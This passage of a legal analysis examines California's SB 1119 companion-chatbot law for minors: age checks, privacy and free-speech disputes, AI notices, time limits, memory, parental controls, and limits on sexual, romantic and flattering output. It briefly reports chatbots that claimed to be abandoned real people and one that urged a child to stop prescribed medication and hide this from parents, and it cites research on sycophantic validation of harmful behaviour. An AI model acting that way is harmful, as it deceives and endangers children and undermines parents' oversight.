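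Character.AI's decision shows that lawsuits and bad publicity can lead a company to exclude minors even when the law doesn't reward it. SB 1119 adds a financial reason to exclude them. That is arguably a good result when the service is built around romance or intense emotional attachment. It is less welcome when the service is a general assistant that teenagers use to study, the kind of tool Newsom wanted to keep available to them when he vetoed AB 1064. But the makers of popular assistants have commercial reasons to keep young users.

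Children who get past a ban have less legal protection than children on services that allow them. The right to sue under Adam's Law covers breaches of the safeguards in section 21812(d), which apply only to operators that allow children. A 14-year-old who enters an adults-only service with a false age probably could not sue under the law if the operator had made a genuine effort to keep children out. Public prosecutors could still act if the age check violated section 21811.

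### Privacy and free speech

The main privacy objection is that a company cannot identify the children among its users without checking the adults too. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, says SB 976 is "mandating mass collection of sensitive data from adults and minors". The objection is especially strong for chatbots. Users ask them about illnesses, debts and sexuality because the conversation feels anonymous, and having to provide a face scan or a driver's license may make it feel less so.

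Age checks also make mistakes. In comments on SB 976, EFF (2025) cited tests of facial age estimation by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. False positive rates exceeded 40% for 17-year-olds, which presumably means the software mistook more than four in ten of them for adults. EFF also cited Australian trial data in which the technology misjudged people of Indigenous or Southeast Asian background more often than others. The proposed rules would require operators to reduce such differences but set no maximum error rate.

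EFF's free-speech objection applies even to the age signal, which reveals little about a user. Once a developer knows that a user is a minor, other laws may make the developer liable for what that user sees. EFF expects developers to block lawful material as a precaution, and calls the result "a recipe for censorship". EFF (2026) considers AB 1043 unconstitutional even without the provisions on browsers and websites. SB 1119 gives some support to the worry about blocking lawful material, since an operator can avoid most of the chapter's requirements by turning away every minor.

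Other privacy advocates disagree. In comments on the proposed SB 976 rules, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) praised them as protecting both privacy and speech. The rules would let operators collect only the data they need for the check and require them to delete it as soon as they have complied. These limits, together with the ban on making government identification the only method, address much of the privacy objection if companies obey them, though they offer less reassurance to a user who does not trust a company to delete a photograph.

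Returning to SB 243's actual-knowledge standard would require companies to collect the least data, but a company that avoided learning its users' ages would again have few duties toward the children among them.

The best defense of SB 1119 is that it does not force any operator to examine faces or documents. Operators start with the age signal, and they can avoid further checks by giving every user the children's safeguards. How much privacy this preserves will depend on how many operators are willing to offer adults a more limited product.

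### The lawsuits over SB 976

NetChoice sued to block SB 976 and has mostly lost so far. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided in September 2025, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, largely upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the law. The panel did not decide whether the age checks violate the First Amendment. It found that challenge premature because the requirement would not start until 2027, The San Joaquin Valley Sun reported in *Appeals court largely upholds Calif. Law limiting social media for children*. The panel blocked a separate rule on hiding like counts from children and sent the case back to the lower court to adjust its order. NetChoice may be able to renew its challenge to the age checks once they apply.

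Meta, Google and TikTok have brought their own suits and asked for an injunction against several provisions, including section 27001(a), which contains the age standard that SB 1119 borrows. District Judge Edward Davila refused in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated 5 August. Later that month he declined to block the law while the companies appealed, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). EPIC, which supported the state, says in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the August ruling found the addictive design of the companies' feeds was not protected speech. That reasoning would not settle a dispute over age checks, which can keep adults from lawful speech however the feed is designed.

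A decision on the Age-Appropriate Design Code may be more relevant to SB 1119, because the Code offers a similar choice between estimating ages and protecting everyone. In March 2026 another Ninth Circuit panel held that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to defeat the age-estimation requirement. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reported that the panel based this holding on the evidence before it. NetChoice could therefore still win with a stronger record.

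None of these cases challenges SB 1119. But if a court struck down SB 976's age standard, chatbot operators would have a strong argument against having to apply it under section 21811(a)(2). They could still use the age signal for apps, but a website that could not determine its visitors' ages would have to apply the children's safeguards to all of them.

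## AI disclosure, break reminders and time limits

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's AI disclosure for minors but makes it more detailed. It replaces the break reminder every three hours with reminders at no fixed interval, and it adds default time limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. While those limits are on, they interrupt a child much sooner than SB 243's reminder would. If a parent lifts them, the child is no longer guaranteed a reminder every three hours.

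### The AI notice

Section 21812(d)(4) requires a mechanism for telling a child that they are interacting with AI or receiving AI-generated content. The notice must use language and a format appropriate for a child, and the operator must repeat it "periodically during extended interactions".

SB 243 does not specify the wording of its disclosure, so an operator can give a nine-year-old the same sentence it gives a 17-year-old. SB 1119 prohibits this if the nine-year-old would not understand the sentence. Section 21812(d)(2) also requires disclosures "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child", so a line of small gray type at the bottom of the screen would probably not be enough. Neither law specifies when the first notice must appear.

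SB 1119 does not change section 22602(a), so operators must still disclose that a chatbot is AI to users of any age who might otherwise take it for a human. This disclosure is largely redundant for children on services that admit them, because SB 1119 requires its own notice even when nobody would be misled. Section 22602(a) still matters for adults and for children who use a false age to get into an adults-only service.

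### Reminders with no fixed interval

SB 1119 separates the two messages in SB 243's three-hourly notification. The reminder that the chatbot is not human is now part of the AI notice. Section 21812(d)(2) replaces the reminder to take a break with "usage reminders", a term the law does not define. A message telling a child that she has been chatting for 45 minutes would probably count, even if it did not suggest that she stop.

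The law does not define "periodically" or "extended interactions". An operator might argue that an hour is not extended, in which case a child who keeps to the default limits would need to see the AI notice only once per session. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that each missed "periodic" notice would be a separate violation, so an operator that misjudged the undefined interval could be penalized many times.

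SB 1119 is stronger in two ways. First, SB 243 requires the break reminder "by default", which suggests that a user may switch it off. SB 1119 does not list usage reminders or the AI notice among the settings that a parent can change, so an operator should keep both running whatever the parent chooses. Second, under SB 243 a chatbot could follow the reminder by asking the child to stay longer. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently (section 21812(d)(5)(A)(vi)).

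### The default settings

Section 21812(d)(3) requires four default settings on a child's account:

- a limit of one hour on a single continuous session;
- a limit of two hours per day across all the companion chatbots the operator controls;
- no push notifications;
- no persistent conversational memory, which means using earlier conversations in later ones.

Every child's account starts with time limits, but a parent can change or remove them. Lecher's (2026) statement in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law "will impose time limits for minors" therefore describes the default settings.

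The law does not say how long a child must stay away before a new session begins. If a child can close the app after an hour and reopen it a minute later, the session limit is little more than a forceful break reminder, and the daily limit is the main restriction on use. But the daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who has spent two hours on one company's chatbot can move to a competitor's and start again.

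The rule on notifications became stricter as the bill moved through the legislature. The June version barred them only from midnight to 6 a.m. and, on school days, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. The final version requires them to be off at all hours unless a parent allows them. Without that permission, a chatbot app cannot send a child a message at dinner saying that a character misses her.

### Memory, and the rule for users aged 16 and over

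The June version would have put children's accounts in an "ephemeral mode", requiring the operator to permanently delete each conversation within 48 hours. The final version drops that requirement and instead restricts how the chatbot may use old conversations. The operator may still use information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user, maintain device configuration or apply preferences, including educational settings (section 21810.5(m)). For example, a chatbot could use a 12-year-old's preference for step-by-step math explanations, but not her earlier comment that she was upset about a friend, unless it needed that information for her safety.

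The rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store past conversations that the teenager can choose to continue, as long as it does not use them to build a lasting profile. It may also turn on persistent memory by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures. These controls might keep the chatbot from returning to topics the operator has identified as risky for children, or limit the number of turns in a conversation.

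The first part creates a problem for younger children. Because it specifies that reopening an old conversation does not count as memory for a 16-year-old, a court could infer that it does count for a 15-year-old. A cautious operator would then make a ninth grader start a new conversation each time she returned to the same history essay. The drafters may not have intended this, since continuing a saved conversation is arguably not using it in a "future" one.

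OpenAI, which had a stake in this rule, argued that memory lets teenagers continue long learning projects without starting over and helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns across conversations (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). The exception for safety information addresses the second point at any age. The looser rule addresses much of the first, but only for 16- and 17-year-olds.

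### Who can change the settings

Only a parent or legal guardian can change the defaults, through an account linked to the child's. The parental controls must let the parent adjust each setting, so a parent could set the session limit to 90 minutes instead of removing it, or turn on memory and leave notifications off. The controls must also let the parent block access altogether for a child under 16, but the law does not require this for 16- and 17-year-olds.

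If no parent's account is linked, nobody may change the defaults (section 21812(d)(3)(D)). Many children will be in this position, because linking takes some effort and a parent may not know that the child uses the service. To reduce their number, the law requires operators to actively promote the controls with reminders, updates and tutorials. Teachers cannot lift the limits for a class.

Emancipated minors, whom the law treats as independent of their parents, are worse off, apparently because of an oversight. SB 1119 still treats them as children because they are under 18, but section 21810.5(k) does not count their parents as parents. Unless they have a legal guardian, no one can lift their limits until they turn 18. A 17-year-old who lives alone and supports herself would be limited to two hours a day.

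Section 21812 also has no rule on how an operator should verify that a linked "parent" is really a parent. A teenager might open a second account, claim to be her own mother and remove the limits. The age signal makes this harder on her own phone, because it would identify the supposed mother as a child, but she could still use an older friend's phone.

### A 14-year-old who chats for two and a half hours

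Suppose a 14-year-old starts chatting at 7 p.m. and wants to continue without a break until 9:30. The operator knows her age.

| Time | SB 243 | SB 1119, default settings | SB 1119, limits lifted by a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the conversation | An AI disclosure, at no set time | An AI notice she can understand, and usage reminders | The same |
| 8 p.m. | Nothing | The session ends | She can continue |
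| 9:30 p.m. | Nothing | She cannot have chatted this long | Probably at least one repeat of the AI notice by now |
| 10 p.m., if she continues | A reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | She cannot have chatted this long | No reminder due at this particular time |

SB 243 requires no break reminder in this case, because the girl stops half an hour before the first one is due. Under SB 1119's defaults, the operator ends her session at 8 p.m. She could start another, but she would reach her daily limit after one more hour.

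If her mother has lifted both limits, SB 1119 still probably gives her more by 9:30 than SB 243 would. Two and a half hours is an extended interaction on any ordinary reading, so the operator should have repeated the AI notice, and it must also send her usage reminders. But she has less certainty about when reminders are due. An operator that sends none in three hours plainly violates SB 243, while one that sends them every four hours under SB 1119 could argue that this is periodic enough.

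Operators had already built the three-hourly reminder to comply with SB 243, so the sensible ones will probably leave it running.

### Whether it helps to say that a chatbot is not human

The case for these notices is that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it is not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes. They cite several studies in which people knew their chatbot companions were not human and became strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them, and confiding tends to increase attachment.

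The two researchers also think that reminders could do harm. Someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them may feel lonelier when reminded again that it is not a person, and the researchers warn that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this argument on existing research and did not test California's reminder. They call for studies of when reminders should appear and when operators should pause them.

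An experiment on a different kind of conversation supports the first half of their argument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had about 1,500 people talk with a chatbot that tried to persuade them about a policy. One group saw no label, a second saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Afterwards, 98% of the group without a label correctly said they had talked with an AI chatbot, compared with 99% in each of the other groups. Almost a third of the group without a label falsely remembered seeing one.

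People learned almost nothing new from the AI label, but disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. A notice may therefore work better if it gives users information they do not already have, such as that a companion app earns more when they stay longer. SB 1119 does not require such a notice.

There is still a reasonable case for the notices. A young child may be less sure what a chatbot is than the people in this experiment were. People can also know they are talking to a chatbot when asked, but forget it in an emotional conversation. In a 2025 report that the Assembly committee quoted, Minnesota's attorney general wrote that chatbots seem so human that "even trained engineers confuse them with actual humans". But he wrote that this happened despite reminders in the products, which suggests that the reminders had limited effect.

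If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, dropping the three-hour interval has an advantage. SB 243 requires the message that the chatbot is not human to appear on schedule, even if a lonely teenager is describing a terrible day. SB 1119 gives the operator some room to wait for a calmer moment and to send a usage reminder separately.

### Whether time limits help

People who spend more time with chatbots tend to be worse off, but it is hard to tell whether the heavier use is a cause or an effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, who sent and received more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic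 use.

The assigned conditions made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so perhaps people who were already lonely used the chatbot more. If so, a time limit would reduce their chatting without making them less lonely.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 completed the second. Sustained companionship use predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Surveying people a year apart makes it easier to tell what came first, but the study was observational and lost nearly two-thirds of its participants. The researchers adjusted statistically for the dropouts, and the results were similar when they excluded the 108 people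 who had stopped using chatbots.

The finding concerns AI companionship, and limiting that might help if it crowds out friends. But SB 1119's limits count all time equally, including an hour spent on algebra.

None of this research tested a limit on chatbot use. The closest evidence concerns social media use. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a month-long pilot that the department commissioned with 309 families of 13- to 17-year-olds. The pilot tried three restrictions: 15 minutes per app per day, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and removing the apps altogether.

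In DSIT's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026), families reported some improvement in sleep and family life under all three restrictions. The teenagers were frustrated at first and calmer after the first week. They also found ways around every restriction, usually by switching to messaging platforms or another device. The study relied on interviews, so it cannot show how much the restrictions themselves helped. But the workarounds suggest that teenagers might avoid a daily limit that starts afresh with each company by switching to another company's product.

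A stronger test is under way in the English city of Bradford. Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial* describes plans to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, starting in autumn 2026, and to measure anxiety, sleep and bullying. According to the registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, researchers will randomly assign whole school year groups. For six weeks, half will have an app that caps social media at a planned one hour a day and blocks it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. The others will install the app without the limits. Assigning whole year groups makes sense because teenagers may find it easier to stay offline when their classmates are offline too. California's limits will also apply to whole classes, except where parents lift them.

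Teenagers' views are mixed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzed teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots, including their reactions to age restrictions. One teenager recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Others relied on a chatbot to cope and felt that restrictions took away that support. They wanted time to adjust and alternatives. SB 1119 provides for neither when a session runs out, although an operator must still refer a child in crisis to help. A warning ten minutes before the end would be a simple improvement and could also serve as a usage reminder.

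### The objection about schoolwork

TechNet called the time limits a "one-size-fits-all approach". It argued that they might suit some products, but that the definition of a companion chatbot also covers general assistants, such as one a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. It added that fixed limits replace the operator's own risk assessment, which is supposed to match the safeguards to the product.

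The final text has no exception for homework, and a 17-year-old gets the same two hours as a seven-year-old, even though the legislature was willing to relax the memory rule for older teenagers. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter of 28 August that, in any one week, almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users use it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. This suggests that the limits will affect many students who are not looking for a companion, though it is unclear how many would reach the limit because the figure does not measure how long they spend on ChatGPT.

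OpenAI nevertheless supported the bill, saying it preserves access to learning tools. It is less clear whether the company supports the time limits. Neither the letter nor O'Leary's statement lists them among the requirements OpenAI backs, though both list tools that let parents limit use. Both say further study could "improve key provisions", without specifying which. OpenAI's own version for teenagers has break reminders and settings called Quiet Hours and Study Hours.

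The bill's authors did not address schoolwork when it passed. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Wicks said that they had negotiated with stakeholders for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy argued that strict defaults help parents who cannot keep up with every new control. It was writing about privacy settings, but the same reasoning applies to time limits. Children are protected even if their parents do nothing, and a parent can change one setting if a child needs three hours for a research project.

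That answer works well for families with linked accounts but poorly for students whose parents are absent, uninterested or unable to use the controls. These students may have the fewest other sources of homework help.

An exception for schoolwork would have been hard to write because a student who starts with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* may end up discussing her own breakup. The operator would have to monitor the subject of the conversation to know whether the time counted toward the limit. A time limit without the exception is easy for operators to apply and for auditors to check. Operators may be able to avoid this law's time limit by offering a separate study tool that cannot hold a personal conversation. Such a tool probably could not meet a user's social needs, so it would fall outside the definition of a companion chatbot.

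## Sexual content, romance and emotional dependence

SB 243's third provision on minors, section 22602(c)(3), covers only sexually explicit images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. SB 1119 replaces it with section 21812(d)(5), which lists 14 kinds of conduct, including obscene material and flattery. The new list covers written sexual material and simulated romance, which SB 243 mostly does not. But it may permit explicit images of adults that are not legally obscene, and it has no clause on telling a child to have sex.

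### Two legal standards for sexual material

SB 243 takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from federal criminal law. Section 22601(f), in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), adopts the definition in section 2256 of title 18. That section, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, lists actual or simulated intercourse, masturbation, bestiality, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. An image of any of these meets the definition regardless of its artistic merit or whether it shows adults or minors.

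SB 1119 refers instead to "obscene matter" and "sexual abuse material". For obscene matter it uses section 311 of the Penal Code, which FindLaw reproduces. Material is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it meets all three parts of a test:

1. To the average person, applying contemporary statewide standards, it appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. It depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
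3. It lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Section 311 covers written material and recordings as well as pictures, so SB 1119 applies to more kinds of material than SB 243. However, each kind must meet a stricter test to be covered.

The phrase "taken as a whole" is easier to apply to a book or a film than to a chatbot. If a chatbot has talked with a 16-year-old about school for months and one evening writes her an explicit scene, the whole could be the scene, that evening's conversation or the entire history. SB 1119 does not specify which. A court would probably choose one of the first two, since otherwise an operator could offset any amount of obscenity with enough harmless conversation.

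SB 1119 does not define "sexual abuse material" either. It defines "child sexual abuse material" in section 21810.5(e) but then never uses the full phrase, so the omission of "child" may be a drafting mistake. The definition comes from Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3273.65* and covers obscene matter that depicts a minor in sexual conduct, as well as child pornography as federal law defines it, which does not have to be obscene. The federal definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real minor, and pictures altered to show an identifiable minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. If courts read the shorter phrase the same way, SB 1119 still covers realistic sexual images of minors without an obscenity test, and the change of standard matters mainly for images of adults.

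### Where the new rule is narrower and where it is wider

The table shows how both laws apply to outputs a chatbot might produce for a 15-year-old girl whose age the operator knows. "Covered" means the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the output.

| Output | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| An image of two adults having sex that is not legally obscene | Covered | Probably not covered |
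| A realistic fake image of a classmate in a sexual act | Covered | Covered |
| A statement that she should have sex with her boyfriend | Covered | Not expressly covered |
| A legally obscene story | Not covered | Covered |
| An explicit scene in a story with serious literary value | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| "I'm falling in love with you" | Not covered | Covered |

The first row is possible because much of the pornography that adults can lawfully buy is explicit but not obscene. California already has a standard for minors. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 313* defines "harmful matter" with nearly the same test as obscenity, but requires that the material lack serious value "for minors". SB 1119 could have used that definition, which would have covered, for instance, an offensive sexual passage with some literary value for adults but none for a 12-year-old.

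The drafters may have preferred obscenity because the First Amendment does not protect it and courts have already tested California's definition. The California Supreme Court held that an older wording of section 311 was specific enough (16 Cal.3d 71). But the U.S. Supreme Court has long let states keep from minors some sexual material that adults may see, so section 313 would probably have been a safe choice too.

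The third row shows the clearest loss of protection. One sentence advising a girl to have sex with her boyfriend is unlikely to be obscene. It expresses no romantic interest on the chatbot's part, and SB 1119's clause on dangerous encouragement does not mention sex. The drafters may have assumed that the romance clause would be enough. That clause covers many of the worst cases, such as a chatbot persona that courts a child before proposing sex, but not a chatbot that advises a child to have sex with someone else.

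SB 1119 separately requires an operator to reduce the risks it finds in its risk assessment. That duty could fill both gaps, but only if the operator identifies these outputs as likely to cause a covered harm.

Operators are unlikely to relax their filters, because blocking all explicit material for children is simpler than checking each reply against statewide standards and for literary merit as it is generated. The narrower wording matters when a filter fails and a family has to show that the operator violated the law.

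Two phrases in the new rule are also awkward. One clause refers to "engaging in obscene matter" with a child, which presumably means producing or exchanging it, since matter is not an activity. Another mentions a "sexual deepfake" without defining the term. A fake nude of a classmate that shows no sexual act and is not lascivious might therefore fall outside both laws, unless a court reads the term broadly.

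### Romance and the demand to ban simulated friendship

Section 21812(d)(5)(A)(x) covers "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", even if the conversation is not explicit. It therefore covers the "romantic or sensual" conversations that Meta's internal rules reportedly allowed, including the milder ones that SB 300 would have missed.

The clause covers only romantic interest *in the child*, so a chatbot may still help a teenager write a love story or talk through a crush. Role-play is harder to classify. A 16-year-old rehearsing for a school play might ask a chatbot to read the part of her character's fiancé. The lines are addressed to the character, but a filter may be unable to distinguish a real rehearsal from a romantic relationship with the chatbot that a teenager presents as a rehearsal, and a cautious operator might block both.

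Some advocates wanted the law to go further, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1119 for the 1 July hearing. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to "simulate emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship with children". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, wanted to ban design features that simulate intimacy, dependency or emotional need. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective would support SB 1119 only if it borrowed from a New York bill based on AB 1064. The committee's staff suggested that Padilla consider aligning the two bills to better meet the requests for a clear ban.

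The advocates got part of what they wanted. The final version adds clauses on romance, special relationships, emotional reliance and hiding chatbot use from parents, none of which were in the June version. But a chatbot may still tell a child that it is her friend and enjoys her company, as long as it does not claim to have feelings. That condition may be hard to meet, since "I enjoy talking to you" is arguably such a claim.

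The case for a full ban is that friendship with a chatbot may leave less room for friendship with people. The committee's staff quoted a 2026 paper by Fraser and colleagues, *Governing Artificial Intimacy*, which warns that relationships demanding no reciprocity may give young users unrealistic expectations of others. It also reports that users value the comfort and lack of judgment they find in companion chatbots, which often supplement human relationships without replacing them. About half of teenagers have used companion chatbots and 11% use them daily, according to figures the staff took from Minnesota's attorney general. A ban would therefore affect many children they haven't harmed.

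A ban on simulated friendship would also have been hard to reconcile with the definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on the system's ability to meet social needs. A chatbot that could show a child no warmth would hardly be a companion, so the rule might have come close to the total ban that Newsom feared when he vetoed AB 1064. Prohibiting romance while permitting friendship is a reasonable compromise, although a lonely 13-year-old can become dependent on a simulated friend as easily as on a simulated boyfriend.

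### Dangerous encouragement and medical claims

The list in section 21812(d)(5) begins with encouraging a child to engage in self-harm, suicidal ideation, or disordered eating, or to consume narcotics or alcohol. It also covers encouraging a child to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others. AB 1064's list, in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), was broader in places, including drugs generally and participation in illegal activity. A chatbot that urged a 14-year-old to shoplift would have met AB 1064's description but may not meet SB 1119's. A court could also decide that cannabis is not a narcotic under SB 1119.

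A chatbot also may not attempt to diagnose or treat a child's physical, mental or behavioral health unless it is designed for that purpose and regulated both as a medical device and under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected in April that the bill did not distinguish diagnosis and treatment from general wellness suggestions. They had a point, since the two can be hard to tell apart. Telling a child with a rash that she has eczema is a diagnosis, and a general explanation of eczema probably isn't, but suggesting a breathing exercise to a child who says she has panic attacks could be either treatment or ordinary advice.

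A related clause covers chatbots that discourage a child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or an appropriate adult. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking his family's help. The California State Senate said in its press release on the bill's passage that the law also covers manipulative outputs that promote isolation from friends and family, but no clause mentions isolation. If a chatbot told a girl to stop seeing her friends because they were jealous of her, her family would have to argue that the chatbot was encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support.

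Section 21812(d)(5)(B) of SB 1119 still allows a chatbot to give a child age-appropriate information or resources about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances.

### Sentience, special relationships and emotional reliance

SB 243 requires an operator to tell a known minor that the chatbot is not human, but a character in the chat can later contradict the notice. SB 1119 requires the operator to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human. The committee's summary of the June version did not include claims of emotion. Adding them was useful because emotional claims are the most likely to hold a child's attention. In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, 42 state attorneys general cited reports of chatbots that claimed, in conversations with children, to be real people who felt abandoned.

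Read literally, the clause could also cover fiction. A chatbot playing a frightened pirate might say "I'm terrified", and one playing a historical figure in a lesson might say it was born in Ohio. A sensible court would ask whether the chatbot was making the claim about itself or about a character. That distinction is difficult to draw on services where the character is the whole product.

Another clause prohibits the chatbot from claiming that it understands the child because of a special or unique relationship. "Nobody gets you the way I do" clearly violates it. "You told me last week that tests make you nervous" probably does not, because it refers to what the child said without claiming a bond.

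The clause on emotional reliance applies only when a chatbot encourages that reliance. A child may rely on a chatbot for comfort, and the chatbot may comfort her. If she writes that she feels better after talking to it, the safest answer is probably a kind one that also asks who else she can talk to. "You don't need anyone but me" would plainly be encouragement. "I'm always here for you" is a common courtesy, but some courts might also treat it as encouragement.

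### Spending and secrecy

The spending clause covers requests for gifts, in-app purchases or other payments only when the chatbot frames them as necessary to maintain the relationship. It would cover a character that threatened to leave unless a boy bought it a virtual rose, but not an ordinary offer of a premium plan with more voices. The rule is narrow for an industry in which some companies put intimacy behind a paywall, as the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) noted. The romance clause should help by keeping romantic features out of children's versions altogether.

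The last clause on the list covers encouraging or instructing a child to get around parental controls or "conceal usage". It applies to hiding that a child is using the chatbot, but may not apply to hiding what the child and the chatbot discuss. In one case from the attorneys general's letter, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. The "conceal usage" clause would not clearly cover that advice, but the clause on discouraging children from raising health concerns with adults probably would.

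### What "reasonable measures" requires

Compliance with SB 1119 depends on how careful the operator was, whereas AB 1064 would have based an operator's right to offer a chatbot to children on what the chatbot was foreseeably capable of doing.

Suppose an extensively tested homework assistant tells a child that it loves her, once in several million conversations. If the conversation became erotic, that reply would have been evidence under AB 1064 that the chatbot was capable of a prohibited interaction, and the operator might have had to withdraw the product from all children. Under SB 1119, the reply alone does not prove a violation. The family would have to show that the operator's precautions were inadequate, for instance because the operator never tested for romantic replies or ignored earlier complaints.

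The word "reasonable" may have been a late addition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the June version as requiring "measures that prevent" the listed conduct, which suggests a stricter duty. The final text keeps the reasonable-measures standard from SB 243's rule on sexual content.

SB 1119 does not define reasonable measures. Courts would probably consider how serious the harm was, how easily the operator could have prevented it and what similar companies do. The standard would therefore be stricter for obscene images, which companies know how to filter, than for something like excessive flattery, which is harder to detect. It may also become stricter over time, because a precaution that few operators can manage in 2027 may be routine in 2030.

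### From "excessively sycophantic" to "excessive praise or flattery"

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The committee's staff traced it to the stage of training in which developers use human feedback to make a model more helpful. People tend to rate agreement highly, and the model becomes more agreeable. Legislators tried three ways of wording a limit on it:

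| Text | Conduct it targeted |
|---|---|
| AB 1064 (2025) | Putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety |
| SB 1119, June version | "Excessively sycophantic" responses |
| SB 1119, final version | "Excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" |

Under the June version, a response was sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires and its main purpose or effect was to optimize engagement. It was *excessively* sycophantic if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The drafters took this last condition from the definition of a "dark pattern" (a manipulative interface design) in California's consumer privacy law.

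A business coalition led by the Chamber complained that "sycophantic" was a pejorative word with a subjective definition, and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the rule was too vague to comply with and would invite censorship. The objection to vagueness was fair, because an operator reading a single reply could not easily tell whether its main effect was to optimize engagement, or how much it impaired a child's autonomy. The committee's staff suggested clarifying the definition, and the August amendments replaced it.

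The new wording is easier to apply because praise is visible in the text of a conversation. "Excessive" and "disproportionate" still call for judgment, but a parent or an auditor can compare a mediocre essay with a reply that calls it a masterpiece. However, the wording can miss sycophancy that involves no praise. If a boy writes that his friends deserve to be humiliated and the chatbot replies "You're right, they do", it validates him without flattering him. The clause on encouraging severe emotional harm might cover that reply, but it would not cover a chatbot that agreed with a girl that her argument with her sister was entirely her sister's fault.

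The evidence before the legislature was mostly about this kind of agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, March 2026) compared AI answers with crowdsourced answers from people. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often on average. This figure is relative, so if people had approved of the behavior in 40 of 100 cases, the AI would have approved in about 60.

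The researchers also found that after a single interaction with a sycophantic AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more convinced that they had been right. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and wanted to use it again. The researchers concluded that companies have an incentive to keep the harmful behavior.

These results concern willingness after one interaction, so they do not show whether people actually treated others worse or how months of agreement might affect a child. But they support the wording of AB 1064 and the June version of SB 1119 better than the wording that became law, which regulates compliments but does not regulate most agreement.

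### Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words

Section 21812(d)(5) limits what a chatbot may say to a child, so operators may challenge it as a restriction on speech. If a court treated the chatbot's replies as protected speech, most of the clauses would probably face strict scrutiny because they restrict replies based on content. The state would then need to show that each of these clauses was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Protecting children is a compelling interest, but narrow tailoring is often difficult to prove.

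The state's main argument is that a chatbot's output is not a person's speech. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI has no First Amendment rights of its own, any more than a toaster does. In a concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology distances an output from human choice. That reasoning could apply to chatbots, because developers often cannot predict what a chatbot will say. The committee's staff adopted Sunstein's conclusion that the government can stop an AI "operating on its own" without violating the First Amendment.

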